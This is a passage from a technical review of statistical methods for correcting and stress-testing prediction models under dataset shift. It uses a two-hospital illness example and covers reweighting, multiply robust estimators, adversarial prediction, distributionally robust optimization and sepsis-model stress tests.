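because now $q(w)=p(w)$. This weight generally depends on both blocks, so the declaration does not reduce the number of variables in it. It can still simplify the task. If $Z$ records whether a doctor ordered a test, the analyst can fit one model of test ordering at each hospital and divide the two predicted probabilities.

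The declaration also provides a check that the weights average 1 over the source patients at every value of $W$, as they must because $q(z\mid w)$ sums to 1 over $z$. If the estimated weights averaged 1.4 among patients with high blood pressure, they would turn a population with 48% high blood pressure into one with 67%.

The overlap requirement is stricter than under subcovariate shift. Any value of $Z$ that occurs at the target among patients with a given $W$ must also occur at the source among patients with that same $W$. For example, the requirement fails if doctors at the second hospital order the test for young patients but doctors at the first hospital ordered it only for older ones.

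In the age and blood pressure example under (B), older patients make up 60% of both the high and normal blood pressure groups after the shift, compared with 33% and 8% at the first hospital. The weights are therefore 1.8 and 7.8 for older patients with high and normal blood pressure, and 0.6 and 0.43 for younger ones. These weights give the correct illness rate of 49%, whereas the age weights 3 and 0.5 would give 56%. Their second moment is about 3.2, so the effective sample is 32% of the nominal one, compared with 50% under (A). The share of older patients is the same in both versions, but (B) has many more older patients with normal blood pressure, and the first hospital has few.

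### Which features belong in the weights

Correctly partitioning features into those that shift and those that don't doesn't determine which ones the weights should use. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2022), in *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*, examine this for clinical trials whose participants differ from the target population. In their toy example, 75% of trial participants but 30% of the target population carry a mutation that strengthens a treatment's effect. In a simulation with 150 trial participants and a target sample of 1,000, weighting on the mutation recovers the target population's average effect.

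They then consider adding another categorical feature to the weights. If the feature has shifted but does not alter the treatment effect, the variance increases, and larger shifts increase it more. Adding a feature that alters the effect but has not shifted reduces the variance.

The hospital example can also illustrate the first case. Suppose weekend admissions rise from 20% to 60%, independently of age, and that neither illness nor the model's predictions depend on the day of admission. An expert would correctly list the day as a shifting feature. Including it in the weights would double $E_P[w^2]$ from 2 to 4 and reduce the effective sample size from half to a quarter of the actual sample size, without removing any bias.

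Colnet and colleagues' other case applies to blood pressure, which affects illness and is stable given age. Leaving it out of the weights is valid but wastes some information. The table shows why by dividing the variance of the estimated illness rate at the second hospital among the three factors of the target distribution. The figures are in squared percentage points and come from large-sample formulas, for 1,000 records from each hospital and weights estimated from group shares.

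| Factor of the target distribution | Weights on age | Weights on age and blood pressure | Blood pressure given age pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age mix | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Blood pressure given age | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.128 |
| Illness given both | 2.472 | 2.472 | 2.472 |
| Total | 3.935 | 3.647 | 3.583 |

Weighting on age alone estimates the distribution of blood pressure among older patients from the first hospital, which has about 200 of them. Weighting on both features estimates it from the second hospital, which has about 600. Since the staff have declared that this distribution is the same at both hospitals, an analyst can pool all 800 patients, as in the last column. The gains are small here: the standard error is 1.98 percentage points with age weights, 1.91 with weights on both features and 1.89 with pooling. They would be larger if blood pressure explained more of the illness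 within each age group. With dozens of stable features, weights on every feature would lose their advantage over age weights, because most groups would be too small for the large-sample formulas to hold.

Only the second hospital can supply the age mix. If it had 100 records instead of 1,000, the value in that row would rise to 9.83, and adding records from the first hospital would not lower it. In simulations by Colnet and colleagues, the variance likewise stopped falling as the trial grew when the target sample was small.

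### Combining the weights with regressions

Pooling each factor from every population that shares it is the idea behind a general method by Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*. It estimates the target risk of a given model. They arrange the variables in a sequence $U_1,\dots,U_K$ and factor the target distribution as

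$$Q(u_1,\dots,u_K)=Q(u_1)\,Q(u_2\mid u_1)\cdots Q(u_K\mid u_1,\dots,u_{K-1}).$$

For each factor, the analyst specifies which source populations share it with the target. Both readings of a partition fit this scheme. Under subcovariate shift, the variables are ordered $Z$, $W$, $Y$, and the source shares the last two factors. Under reading (B), they are ordered $W$, $Z$, $Y$, and the source shares the first and last factors. Qiu and colleagues call (B) "partial covariate shift" and illustrate it with photographs in which the weather changes but the mix of objects does not.

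Their main results assume that the target also supplies some labeled examples, but a more general version covers a target without labels. For the two hospitals, the estimator needs two regressions and two sets of weights:

- $m_2(z,w)$ predicts the loss from all the features, using the first hospital's outcomes.
- $m_1(z)$ predicts the value of $m_2$ from age alone, using both hospitals' records.
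- $\lambda_1(z)$ is the density ratio of the second hospital to the pooled records.
- $\lambda_2(z,w)$ is the density ratio of the second hospital to the first.

The estimated risk is then

$$\hat r=\underset{\text{second}}{\text{mean}}\,m_1(Z)+\underset{\text{both}}{\text{mean}}\,\lambda_1(Z)\big[m_2(Z,W)-m_1(Z)\big]+\underset{\text{first}}{\text{mean}}\,\lambda_2(Z,W)\big[L-m_2(Z,W)\big].$$

The first term is a plug-in estimate from the regressions, and the other two correct it by weighting the regressions' errors. Qiu and colleagues' general algorithm would estimate $\lambda_2$ with a classifier that uses both age and blood pressure. Under subcovariate shift, this ratio equals $q(z)/p(z)$, so the classifier needs only age.

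If $L$ is illness, the risk is the illness rate. When both regressions are right, the plug-in term is 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 56.4%, and the corrections average zero even if the weights are wrong. If $m_2$ instead predicts a 30% risk for everyone, $m_1$ does too, and the plug-in term is 30%. Correct weights in the last term then add 26.4 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 56.4%. With that same $m_2$ and every weight set to 1, the estimate is 30.8%, as though no shift had occurred.

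With two variables, features and label, this is the doubly robust estimator of ordinary covariate shift. With $K$ variables there are $K-1$ pairs of a regression and a set of weights, and the estimate converges to the true risk if at least one member of every pair is estimated consistently. There are $2^{K-1}$ ways to choose one member from each pair, which is why the estimator is called "multiply robust". Subcovariate shift has three variables, so there are four combinations.

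Qiu and colleagues fit $m_2$ first and then fit $m_1$ to its output rather than to the outcomes, and this order matters. Suppose again that $m_2$ predicts 30% for everyone, $\lambda_2$ is right and $\lambda_1$ is wrongly set to 1. If $m_1$ is fitted to $m_2$, the middle term vanishes and the last term corrects the estimate. If $m_1$ is fitted directly to the outcomes, the plug-in term is already 56.4%, the middle term subtracts only 13.6 points and the last term adds 26.4, giving an estimate of 69%.

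Multiple robustness protects against poor estimates of the regressions and weights, but not against a wrong assumption about which factors the populations share. Qiu and colleagues offer a separate specification test for that assumption. Multiple robustness also guarantees only that the estimator converges. For the usual confidence intervals to be valid, the product of the regression and weight errors in each pair must shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, for instance when each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The estimator is then efficient, meaning that no other regular estimator has a smaller large-sample variance under the same assumptions.

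The efficiency formula shows how much precision the partition adds beyond ordinary covariate shift. Suppose the second hospital has 100 records with known outcomes and the first has 900. An estimate of the illness rate from the second hospital's records alone has a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. If we assume covariate shift and use both hospitals' records, the standard error falls to 3.7. If we also assume that blood pressure is stable given age, it falls to 3.5. Most of the improvement comes from assuming that the relation between features and illness is the same at both hospitals.

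Qiu and colleagues ran simulations to estimate the mean squared error of a fixed predictor from three Gaussian features. They used 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples in total, about 10% of them from the target, and ran each setting 200 times. Under covariate shift, their estimator varied much less than the target-only average when the predictor was the true regression function or a good linear approximation to it. When the predictor was far from the truth, the two estimators performed about equally. Source outcomes help average out label noise, but they contain no information about how often inputs on which a bad predictor fails occur in the target.

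When Qiu and colleagues misspecified either the regression or the weights, the estimates still seemed to converge, though with visible bias in a scenario that combined a poor predictor with a noise-free label. The estimator was substantially biased when the relation between features and label differed between the populations. They also trained a logistic regression on a curved relationship that it could not represent. Pooling source and target data without weights gave clearly biased coefficients, while their method gave nearly unbiased ones with less variance than using the target data alone. All these simulations used a two-part factorization, with features and label, so they support the method's general behaviour but do not test the three-part version needed when the features are partitioned.

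### A predictor that plays against an adversary

A weighted estimate can have a wide confidence interval, but a model trained with weights may still give a confident prediction for a patient unlike any in its training data. Liu and Ziebart build the caution into the predictions. They set up a game in which one player, the predictor, chooses label probabilities $\hat P(y\mid x)$ and the other, an adversary, chooses the label probabilities $\check P(y\mid x)$ that generate the outcomes. The adversary tries to make the predictor's loss on the target inputs as large as possible. With the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, the game is

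$$\min_{\hat P}\max_{\check P}\;E_{X\sim Q,\,Y\sim\check P}\big[-\log\hat P(Y\mid X)\big].$$

The training data restrict the adversary. For a chosen list of statistics $\phi(x,y)$, its labels must reproduce the averages observed at the source:

$$E_{X\sim P,\,Y\sim\check P}\big[\phi(X,Y)\big]=E_P\big[\phi(X,Y)\big].$$

One such statistic might be the share of patients who are both older and ill. If the list included the illness count in each of the four groups of the running example, the adversary would have no choices left, and the predictor would learn the four risks. With many features, the list has to be much coarser. The adversary can then choose unfavourable labels for inputs that are common at the target and rare at the source, since these inputs barely affect the source averages.

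The best reply to this adversary, which Liu and Ziebart had derived in earlier work and called robust bias-aware prediction, is

$$\hat P(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\right),$$

where $\theta$ is a vector of fitted parameters. The fraction is the inverse of the importance weight. Where the source has few examples relative to the target, it is close to zero, and the predicted probabilities approach a uniform guess.

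With many features, this happens almost everywhere, and the predictions become useless. Liu and Ziebart therefore introduce a *generalization distribution* $g$, the distribution of inputs to which they assume the training statistics carry over. The constraints weight each source example by $g(x)/p(x)$, and the fraction in the predictor becomes $g(x)/q(x)$. If $g$ is the source distribution, the method is the same as robust bias-aware prediction. If $g$ is the target distribution, the constraints use the full importance weights and the fraction in the predictor is 1, so the method reduces to importance-weighted logistic regression, which stays confident everywhere. In a two-dimensional example with 5% of the labels flipped, Liu and Ziebart widened $g$ step by step from the source to the target. The test loss improved at first, then got worse once $g$ reached the target.

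### Different caution for different features

A partition enters the game through the choice of $g$, which can differ from one view, or group of features, to the next. For a view $x_v$ that Liu and Ziebart expect to generalize, $g$ is the intermediate distribution described earlier, with the source's distribution of $x_v$ and the target's distribution of the remaining features $x_{-v}$ given $x_v$. The constraints for that view use the partial weights

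$$\frac{P_{\text{test}}(x_{-v}\mid x_v)}{P_{\text{train}}(x_{-v}\mid x_v)}.$$

With $W$ as the generalizing view and $Z$ as the rest, this is $q(z\mid w)/p(z\mid w)$, the weight derived above for reading (B). Statistics that involve only $Z$ keep their unweighted constraints. The resulting predictor is

$$\hat P(y\mid z,w)\;\propto\;\exp\left(\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}\,\theta_W\cdot\phi_W(w,y)+\frac{p(z,w)}{q(z,w)}\,\theta_Z\cdot\phi_Z(z,y)\right).$$

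In version (B) of the hospital example, blood pressure has the same distribution at both hospitals, so $p(w)/q(w)=1$. An older patient with normal blood pressure has an importance weight of 7.8. The original robust method divides this patient's entire log-odds by 7.8, leaving a prediction close to 50%. The view-based method divides only the age term and leaves the blood pressure term unchanged.

To estimate the partial weights, Liu and Ziebart train two classifiers to tell source from target, one on all the features and one on $x_v$, and divide the odds from the first by the odds from the second. They find $\theta$ by gradient descent on the source examples. With $m$ examples, they bound the excess worst-case loss by a quantity that shrinks as $1/m$. The bound assumes exact density ratios, so it leaves out the error from estimating them, which is often the largest error.

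Their experiments with views used four small public datasets and a collection of documents. From each of the four, they drew 30 pairs of biased samples, with 100 training and 100 test examples. The document task was to sort texts into six categories using each text in two languages, and one of the languages changed between training and testing. In a typical run, they trained on English and French and tested on German and French, with 500 documents in each sample and 100 numerical features per language. The table gives the log loss, where lower is better.

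| Data | View-based | Robust, one view | Logistic regression | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (7 features) | 1.039 | 1.105 | 1.385 | 1.299 |
| Vertebral (6 features) | 0.577 | 0.830 | 0.811 | 0.810 |
| Vehicle (18 features) | 1.68 | 1.82 | 2.82 | 2.59 |
| Spam (57 features) | 0.853 | 1.804 | 1.981 | 0.969 |
| English, French → German, French | 1.88 | 2.44 | 11.04 | 10.39 |
| English, German → French, German | 1.69 | 2.38 | 6.53 | 6.15 |
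| Italian, German → French, German | 1.96 | 2.48 | 8.40 | 7.59 |
| English, Italian → German, Italian | 1.94 | 2.54 | 12.72 | 8.31 |

The view-based classifier had the lowest loss in every row, although on Seed its lead over the one-view robust method was not statistically significant. On the documents, logistic regression and importance weighting did worse than random guessing. The one-view method stayed close to random because it treated the whole input as shifted, including the language that had not changed.

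These tests favour a cautious method because the log loss penalises overconfidence heavily and the samples were small. The document task also strains the covariate shift assumption, since its features summarised English texts in training and German texts in testing, and there is little reason for them to relate to the categories in the same way. No expert supplied the partition. For the four datasets, Liu and Ziebart instead treated each feature as a view and let it generalize if its source and target distributions differed by less than 0.1 in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This rule compares each feature's overall distribution, so it suits (B) better than it suits subcovariate shift.

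A separate experiment measured classification errors instead of log loss. It treated all the features as one view, so it provides no evidence about partitions. The robust classifier's accuracy on the four datasets ranged from 55% to 83%. A support vector machine's accuracy ranged from 50% to 82% and was identical with and without importance weights.

### Reliance on the partition and caution where data are thin

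The reduced weight depends entirely on the partition. If blood pressure given age has changed, the weight $q(z)/p(z)$ is wrong, and more data will not correct the estimate. Qiu and colleagues' estimator depends on the partition just as much wherever it pools a factor that the staff have declared shared.

Liu and Ziebart's game depends on it less. Under covariate shift, the true label probabilities satisfy the adversary's constraints whatever weights the analyst puts on the source examples, because both sides of each constraint use the same weights and the same source inputs. With enough data, the adversary can therefore choose the true probabilities under any choice of views, so the worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss under those probabilities. A poor choice of views makes the predictions less confident than necessary, or makes the constraints noisy because the partial weights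 are large. The game still requires the covariate shift assumption and decent estimates of the density ratios.

The two approaches also respond differently to scarce data. When the first hospital has few older patients, reduced weights give a small effective sample and a wide confidence interval for the overall risk, but a model trained with those weights can still be as confident about a 90-year-old as about a 50-year-old. The game makes the individual prediction less confident, which is more useful to a doctor treating one patient but less useful to a manager estimating next year's illness rate.

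However, the game does not always make predictions more cautious. Where the source has relatively more examples than the target, the fraction $p(x)/q(x)$ exceeds 1 and makes predictions more extreme. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, note that large values of this fraction lead to overconfident predictions. Such overconfidence may explain why the one-view robust method had a loss of 1.804 on the Spam data, worse than a coin flip's loss of at most 1.

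Their remedy sets a cap $C$, gives each training example the weight $\beta(x)=\min(q(x)/p(x),\,C)$, and multiplies each prediction's log-odds by $\alpha(x)=\min(C\,p(x)/q(x),\,1)$. Since $\alpha(x)q(x)=\beta(x)p(x)$ everywhere, the weighted training averages match the weighted target averages even if neither population covers the other. For given parameters, $\alpha$ changes a prediction's confidence but not its most likely label.

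With $C=1$ in the running example, older patients count once in training instead of three times, and the model divides their log-odds by 3. Younger patients keep their training weight of 0.5, and their log-odds stay unchanged instead of doubling. The effective sample rises from 50% to 90% of the records, but predictions become less confident for the older patients, who make up most of the second hospital's admissions. Segovia-Martín and colleagues do not use a partition, but under subcovariate shift both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on age alone, so the hospital could estimate them from the same two age distributions as before.

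## Theory when the target is unknown: worst cases over the chosen features

All the corrections so far need some information about the second hospital, if only the ages of its patients. A company that wants to sell the model to hospitals it has never worked with has no such information, and neither does a regulator judging whether the model is safe. They can still calculate a worst-case risk, the largest expected loss over a stated set of possible target distributions. *Distributionally robust optimization*, or DRO, means choosing the model with the lowest worst-case risk.

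The worst case depends on which hospitals are in the set. If any hospital is possible, the worst one admits only the kind of patient on whom the model does worst, and the calculation is of little use. A partition excludes many hospitals by holding part of the distribution fixed. For example, if only the age mix can shift, the set excludes a hospital where 75-year-olds have the blood pressure of teenagers.

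### The worst subpopulation of a given size

A partition determines which features can move but not how far, so the set also needs a limit on the size of the shift. Duchi and colleagues set this limit by considering subpopulations. The target can be any group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the source population. Formally, the source distribution of the features has to be a mixture

$$P_X=a\,Q_0+(1-a)\,Q_1\quad\text{with } a\ge\alpha,$$

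where $Q_0$ is the target, $Q_1$ is everyone else, and $\alpha$ is the minimum proportion.

This is the same as capping the importance weights at $1/\alpha$. If the target is a third of the source population, no kind of patient can be more than three times as common in the target as in the source, because the source would not contain enough of them. Conversely, any target whose weights never exceed the cap is a subpopulation of the required size. The largest weight in the running example is 3, so a company that chose $\alpha=1/3$ would have covered the second hospital without knowing anything about it.

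To find the worst subpopulation, sort the cases by $\ell_f(x)$, the model's average loss on cases with features $x$, and keep the worst share $\alpha$. The worst-case risk is the average over that share, a quantity that financial analysts call the conditional value at risk. Duchi and colleagues use its dual form,

$$R_\alpha(f)=\min_\eta\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\,E_P\big[(\ell_f(X)-\eta)_+\big]+\eta\right\},$$

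where $(t)_+$ is $t$ if $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The best $\eta$ is the cut-off that separates the worst share from the rest. The dual form replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, standard software can optimise the parameters and $\eta$ together.

So far, every feature can shift. To restrict the shift to $Z$, Duchi and colleagues treat $Z$ as the features and the pair $(W,Y)$ as the outcome, as described earlier. The formula stays the same, except that $\ell_f(Z)$, the average loss over all cases with the same $Z$, replaces $\ell_f(X)$. The model can still use $W$.

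### A worst case by hand

Suppose a model has learned the four risks in the running example and predicts whichever outcome is more likely. It is wrong for 10% of younger patients with normal blood pressure, 30% of younger patients with high blood pressure, 50% of older patients with normal blood pressure and 10% of older patients with high blood pressure. Its error rate at the first hospital is 18%. Let $\alpha=1/3$.

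If only the age mix can change, the worst case depends only on the error rate in each age group. That rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18% for younger patients and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18% for older patients, so no change in the age mix can raise this model's error rate.

If both features can shift freely, the worst third of the population contains all the older patients with normal blood pressure (4% of the total) and most of the younger patients with high blood pressure (29.3%). The error rate is then

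$$\frac{0.04\times 50\%+0.293\times 30\%}{0.333}=32\%.$$

At this imaginary hospital, every younger patient has high blood pressure and no older patient does. A doctor would immediately dismiss this scenario, and the partition excludes it.

The same calculation works for the illness rate, which a manager might need for planning. If only age shifts, the worst case has 60% older patients and an illness rate of 56%, as at the second hospital. With $\eta$ = 0.18, the dual form gives the same answer, 3 × 0.2 × (0.82 − 0.18) + 0.18 = 0.564. If both features can shift freely, the worst illness rate is 61%.

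| What can change | Worst illness rate | Worst error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 18% |
| Age mix, with blood pressure given age fixed (A) | 56% | 18% |
| Age given blood pressure, with overall blood pressure fixed (B) | 53% | 24% |
| Age and blood pressure together | 61% | 32% |
| Age, blood pressure and the outcome | 92% | 54% |

### Why joint shifts give such pessimistic answers

The last row of the table comes from *joint* DRO, which earlier researchers had studied. It lets the features and the label shift together, so the worst third consists of individual patients instead of kinds of patients. All the misclassified patients, 18% of the total, fit into that third, so the error rate triples to 54%. Even a perfect model of the risks would misclassify many of these patients, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

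Duchi and colleagues call their own version *marginal* DRO, since only the distribution of the features shifts. It averages out this bad luck before it looks for the worst cases. For any cut-off $\eta$,

$$\big(E[L\mid X]-\eta\big)_+\;\le\;E\big[(L-\eta)_+\mid X\big],$$

so the marginal worst case can never exceed the joint one. Averaging over $W$ as well lowers the worst case again, or leaves it unchanged, for the same reason. A partition with fewer shifting features therefore never gives a higher worst-case risk, though the lower figure is only a guarantee if the partition is right.

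The difference also affects which model is best. In an example from Duchi and colleagues, the model is a straight line through the origin. On the left, 15% of the points follow $y=-x$ exactly, and on the right the other 85% follow $y=x$ with a lot of noise. Ordinary training gives a slope of 1, with an average error of 1 on the left and 0.8 on the right. Joint DRO puts more weight on the points with the largest individual errors, which are mostly on the right because of the noise. Marginal DRO puts more weight on regions where the average error is large, in this case the left-hand group, and gives a compromise slope near zero.

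Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, make a similar criticism of joint worst cases in work on prediction intervals. Target inputs show how the features have changed, but not how $Y$ given $X$ has changed. They therefore reweight the source data for the change in the features and use a worst case only for the change in $Y$ given $X$, with a bound on how far that distribution can move. To cover the worst case, they widen the interval by taking a higher quantile of the reweighted errors. If the bound is zero, their method reduces to ordinary reweighting.

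### Estimating the worst case from one sample

The dual form requires the average loss $\ell_f(x)$ at each $x$, but most datasets contain only one outcome for each set of features. When several people label the same item, their labels can stand in for repeated outcomes, so the loss can be averaged over them. With $n$ items and $m$ labels for each, Duchi and colleagues bound the error of the resulting estimate by a multiple of $1/\sqrt{\min(m,n)}$.

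Without repeated labels, they assume that similar cases have similar average losses. They also replace the average in the dual form with an average of $p$-th powers, for some $p$ between 1 and 2, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. For $p=2$, their estimator essentially minimises

$$\frac1\alpha\left[\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\Big(L_i-\frac1n\sum_j(B_{ij}-B_{ji})-\eta\Big)_+^2}+\frac{K}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert B_{ij}\right]+\eta$$

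over $\eta$, the model's parameters and the non-negative numbers $B_{ij}$. Each $B_{ij}$ moves some loss from example $i$ to example $j$, at a cost that grows with the distance between them. An unlucky patient can cheaply pass excess loss to similar patients who were luckier. Only regions where the loss is high on average stay above the cut-off.

The constant $K$ sets the penalty on these transfers. When $K$ is zero, there is no penalty and the method reduces to ordinary training, while a very large $K$ prevents transfers and gives joint DRO. With a partition, the distance would depend on $Z$ alone, so the method could transfer losses between any two 80-year-olds, whatever their blood pressure.

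The guarantee for this estimator is weak when there are many features, because the excess worst-case risk shrinks as $n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}$ with $d$ features. For $p=2$ and nine features, halving it would take about a thousand times as much data. A partition does not automatically improve the exponent, because the proof compares features and outcomes jointly, and moving $W$ from the features to the outcomes leaves the total number of variables unchanged. The estimate is less likely to be too optimistic than this rate suggests, because it becomes a valid upper bound on the risk at the faster rate $n^{-1/4}$.

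A partition helps a great deal when $Z$ takes only a few values. The first hospital has many patients in each age group, and their outcomes serve as repeated labels. The company can average the loss within each group and sort the groups, without transfers or smoothness assumptions. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that these simple averages converge at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

Duchi and colleagues also allow for covariate shift that holds only approximately, as when an unrecorded variable such as income affects the outcome and differs between groups. If this variable can change the average loss at any $x$ by at most $\delta$, they add a term that grows with $\delta$ to the penalty on each transfer. The resulting method ranges from marginal DRO at $\delta=0$ to joint DRO when $\delta$ is very large.

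### Experiments on word pairs, wine and reoffending

Duchi and colleagues first tested marginal DRO on a version of the straight-line example with up to 50 features. They trained it with $\alpha=0.3$, although the true minority was 15% of the population, and measured the loss on the worst 5%. With up to ten features, it was substantially better than both ordinary training and joint DRO once there were about 500 examples. With 50 features, it needed more than 1,000 examples to beat both. In a separate test, its loss was at most 1.2 times that of the ideal model for every group size they tested.

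The first of three tests on real datasets used similarity ratings from 0 to 10 that 13 people had given to each of several hundred word pairs. Models trained on 1,989 individual ratings all had a low average error. On the worst 5% or so of word pairs, however, ordinary training did little better than random guessing. Joint DRO cut that error by nearly half, and marginal DRO cut it further. This test is the most trustworthy of the three because the repeated ratings allow a direct estimate of the worst-case loss.

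For the second dataset, they trained linear models to predict quality scores from the chemical properties of 1,500 red wines and tested them on white wines. Marginal DRO had a lower loss than the other two methods for values of $K$ from 0.1 to 300, both on all white wines and on the worst groups. White wines are not a subpopulation of red wines, and the relation between chemistry and quality probably differs between them, so the theory does not explain this result. The result suggests that the method can help when its assumptions don't hold, but it comes from only one pair of populations.

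The third dataset, COMPAS, records whether people with criminal convictions reoffended. Duchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers with $\alpha=0.4$ and split the test data into two groups in seven ways, for example into women and men. For each split they recorded the higher of the two groups' error rates, averaged over 100 random divisions into training and test data.

| Split | Ordinary training | Change with joint DRO ($p=1$) | Change with marginal DRO ($K=0.001$) |
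|---|---|---|---|
| Old or not | 37.7% | +5.8 | −1.1 |
| Young or not | 44.6% | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Black or not | 37.7% | +5.2 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic or not | 37.5% | +7.4 | −2.1 |
| Other race or not | 37.9% | +6.6 | −2.6 |
| Female or not | 37.5% | +5.9 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanor or not | 37.6% | +5.1 | −1.8 |

Joint DRO raised the worse group's error in every split, and its $p=2$ version raised it more, by 4.0 to 10.9 points. Marginal DRO lowered the worse group's error in six of the seven splits, but not in the split by youth, which had the highest error rate. The gains were small, with margins of error of about one point. Duchi and colleagues write that the largest reduction, 3 points, was for young versus old, but their figures for the two age splits do not support this.

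The three experiments are evidence that marginal worst cases are more useful than joint ones. But every feature could shift in all three, so they don't test whether restricting the shift to a few chosen features helps further.

### A stress test that holds the patients fixed

Subbaswamy and colleagues' method evaluates an already trained model. It does require the user to choose mutable variables $Z$ and immutable variables $W$, as in reading (B), along with a population share $\alpha$. The method then looks for the subpopulation of that size on which the model performs worst, while keeping the distribution of $W$ the same as in the whole population.

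The objective is

$$\max_{h}\;\frac1\alpha\,E_P\big[h(Z,W)\,\ell_f(Z,W)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_P\big[h(Z,W)\mid W\big]=\alpha .$$

The function $h$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of each kind of patient that enters the subpopulation. The constraint requires the subpopulation to include the same share $\alpha$ of patients at every value of $W$. If age is immutable, a bad hospital therefore cannot be constructed by including a larger share of elderly patients.

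In the running example, let age be mutable and blood pressure immutable, with $\alpha=1/3$. The worst third of the patients with high blood pressure are all younger, and their error rate is 30%. In the worst third of those with normal blood pressure, 23% are older, and the error rate is 19.2%. The overall error is 0.48 × 30% + 0.52 × 19.2% = 24%, the figure for (B) in the table above. This is lower than the 32% for a free shift in both features, because blood pressure has to keep its overall distribution, but higher than the 18% for (A), because the relation between age and blood pressure can change.

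The dual form now has a separate cut-off $\eta(W)$ for each value of the immutable variables. To estimate the worst-case risk, Subbaswamy and colleagues divide the data into folds. For each fold, they use the remaining data to fit a model $\hat\ell$ of the average loss, and then a model $\hat\eta$ of the cut-off by quantile regression. The estimate is the mean over all examples of

$$\hat\eta(W)+\frac1\alpha\big(\hat\ell(Z,W)-\hat\eta(W)\big)_+ +\frac1\alpha\,\mathbf 1\{\hat\ell(Z,W)>\hat\eta(W)\}\,\big(L-\hat\ell(Z,W)\big).$$

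The first two terms come from the dual form. The last term uses the observed losses to correct errors in $\hat\ell$, much as the doubly robust estimators in the previous section correct their regressions.

With this correction, the estimate converges at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ and has valid confidence intervals, even when the two fitted models converge more slowly. Under some regularity conditions, the models' largest errors only need to shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$. Small subpopulations remain difficult because the variance grows as $1/\alpha^2$. The method also requires overlap, so it cannot use emergency department records to estimate how a model would perform in intensive care.

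### The stress test on a sepsis model

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the test to models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to a hospital they call Hospital A, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis. They held out 10,000 patients for evaluation. The mutable variable was whether a doctor had ordered a laboratory test, and the immutable ones were age, sex and whether the patient had sepsis.

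This experiment falls outside covariate shift because it makes the diagnosis immutable and doctors order tests partly on suspicion of sepsis, as in the example for reading (C).

The researchers checked one prediction against a real change. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, which is in the same network and had otherwise similar patients. The worst subpopulation at Hospital A also had an ordering rate of 23% when the share was 0.39. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and its accuracy at Hospital B was about equal to the estimated worst case for that share, well inside the 95% confidence interval.

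This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and the researchers needed Hospital B's ordering rate to know which share to look at. Accuracy is also a crude measure for a rare disease, since a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for 97.9% of Hospital A's patients.

As the share fell, the link between test orders and sepsis weakened in the worst subpopulations, so the model would do worst at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. Doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly. In every subpopulation the model was more accurate than qSOFA, a simple warning score already in use.

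Subbaswamy and colleagues compared this model with one they trained on data reweighted to make test orders roughly unrelated to age, sex and sepsis. The second model's performance fell less as the share shrank. Its advantage was statistically significant at shares of 0.1 and below, so the reweighting helped most when the change in testing policy was extreme.

### Limiting how far a testing policy can move

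A population share can be hard to interpret. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, show this with an invented example where half of all patients are ill. Doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of the ill and 27% of the healthy. The result tends to be higher in ill patients, and a model predicts illness from whether the test was ordered and, if so, its result.

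When the diagnosis is immutable and the share is below 27%, the worst subpopulation in the stress test contains only healthy patients who were tested and ill patients who were not, because these two groups are large enough to fill it without any other patients. Even a share of 20%, which may sound moderate, therefore implies a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no ill ones.

Thams and colleagues instead describe the shift with a few parameters. In the example, the new testing policy is

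$$Q(O=1\mid Y)=\sigma\big(-1+2Y+\delta_0+\delta_1Y\big),$$

where $O=1$ means that a doctor ordered the test and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts log-odds to a probability. The parameter $\delta_0$ changes the log-odds of a test for everyone, and $\delta_1$ adds a further change for the ill. The user limits the size of these parameters and can translate the limit into testing rates to see if it is realistic. The possible targets within the limit form the *parametric robustness set*. The method also allows several distributions to shift at once, such as the age mix and the testing policy, with a causal diagram as one guide to which can move.

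When Thams and colleagues varied only $\delta_0$, a small rise in testing slightly improved the model's predictions and a large rise made them worse. The predictions were worse after a fall in testing than after an equal rise. A worst case over a population share does not show how the loss depends on the policy in this way.

### When unstable test information is still worth using

One way to protect a model from changes in testing is to ignore all information about tests. Thams and colleagues argue that this can be too cautious when the changes are limited. A simplified version of their example shows when ignoring that information is better than using it.

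Suppose one model predicts a 73% risk of illness for patients with a test order and 27% for the rest, without using the result. Another ignores tests and predicts 50% for everyone. At the source, the first model's log loss (in natural logarithms) is 0.58, and the second's is 0.69. If doctors now test a fraction $b$ of the ill and $a$ of the healthy, the first model's loss becomes

$$0.81-\tfrac12(b-a),$$

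while the second model's loss stays at 0.69. The test order remains worth using as long as doctors test the ill at a rate at least 24 percentage points higher than the healthy. At the source the gap is 46 points.

Raising the log-odds of a test by 1 for everyone means testing 88% of the ill and 50% of the healthy. The gap shrinks to 38 points, and the model that uses test orders still does better than the one that doesn't, with a loss of 0.62. If the log-odds rise by 2, the gap is 22 points and the model that uses test orders does slightly worse, with a loss of 0.70. Under an unrealistic policy of testing only healthy patients, its loss is 1.31.

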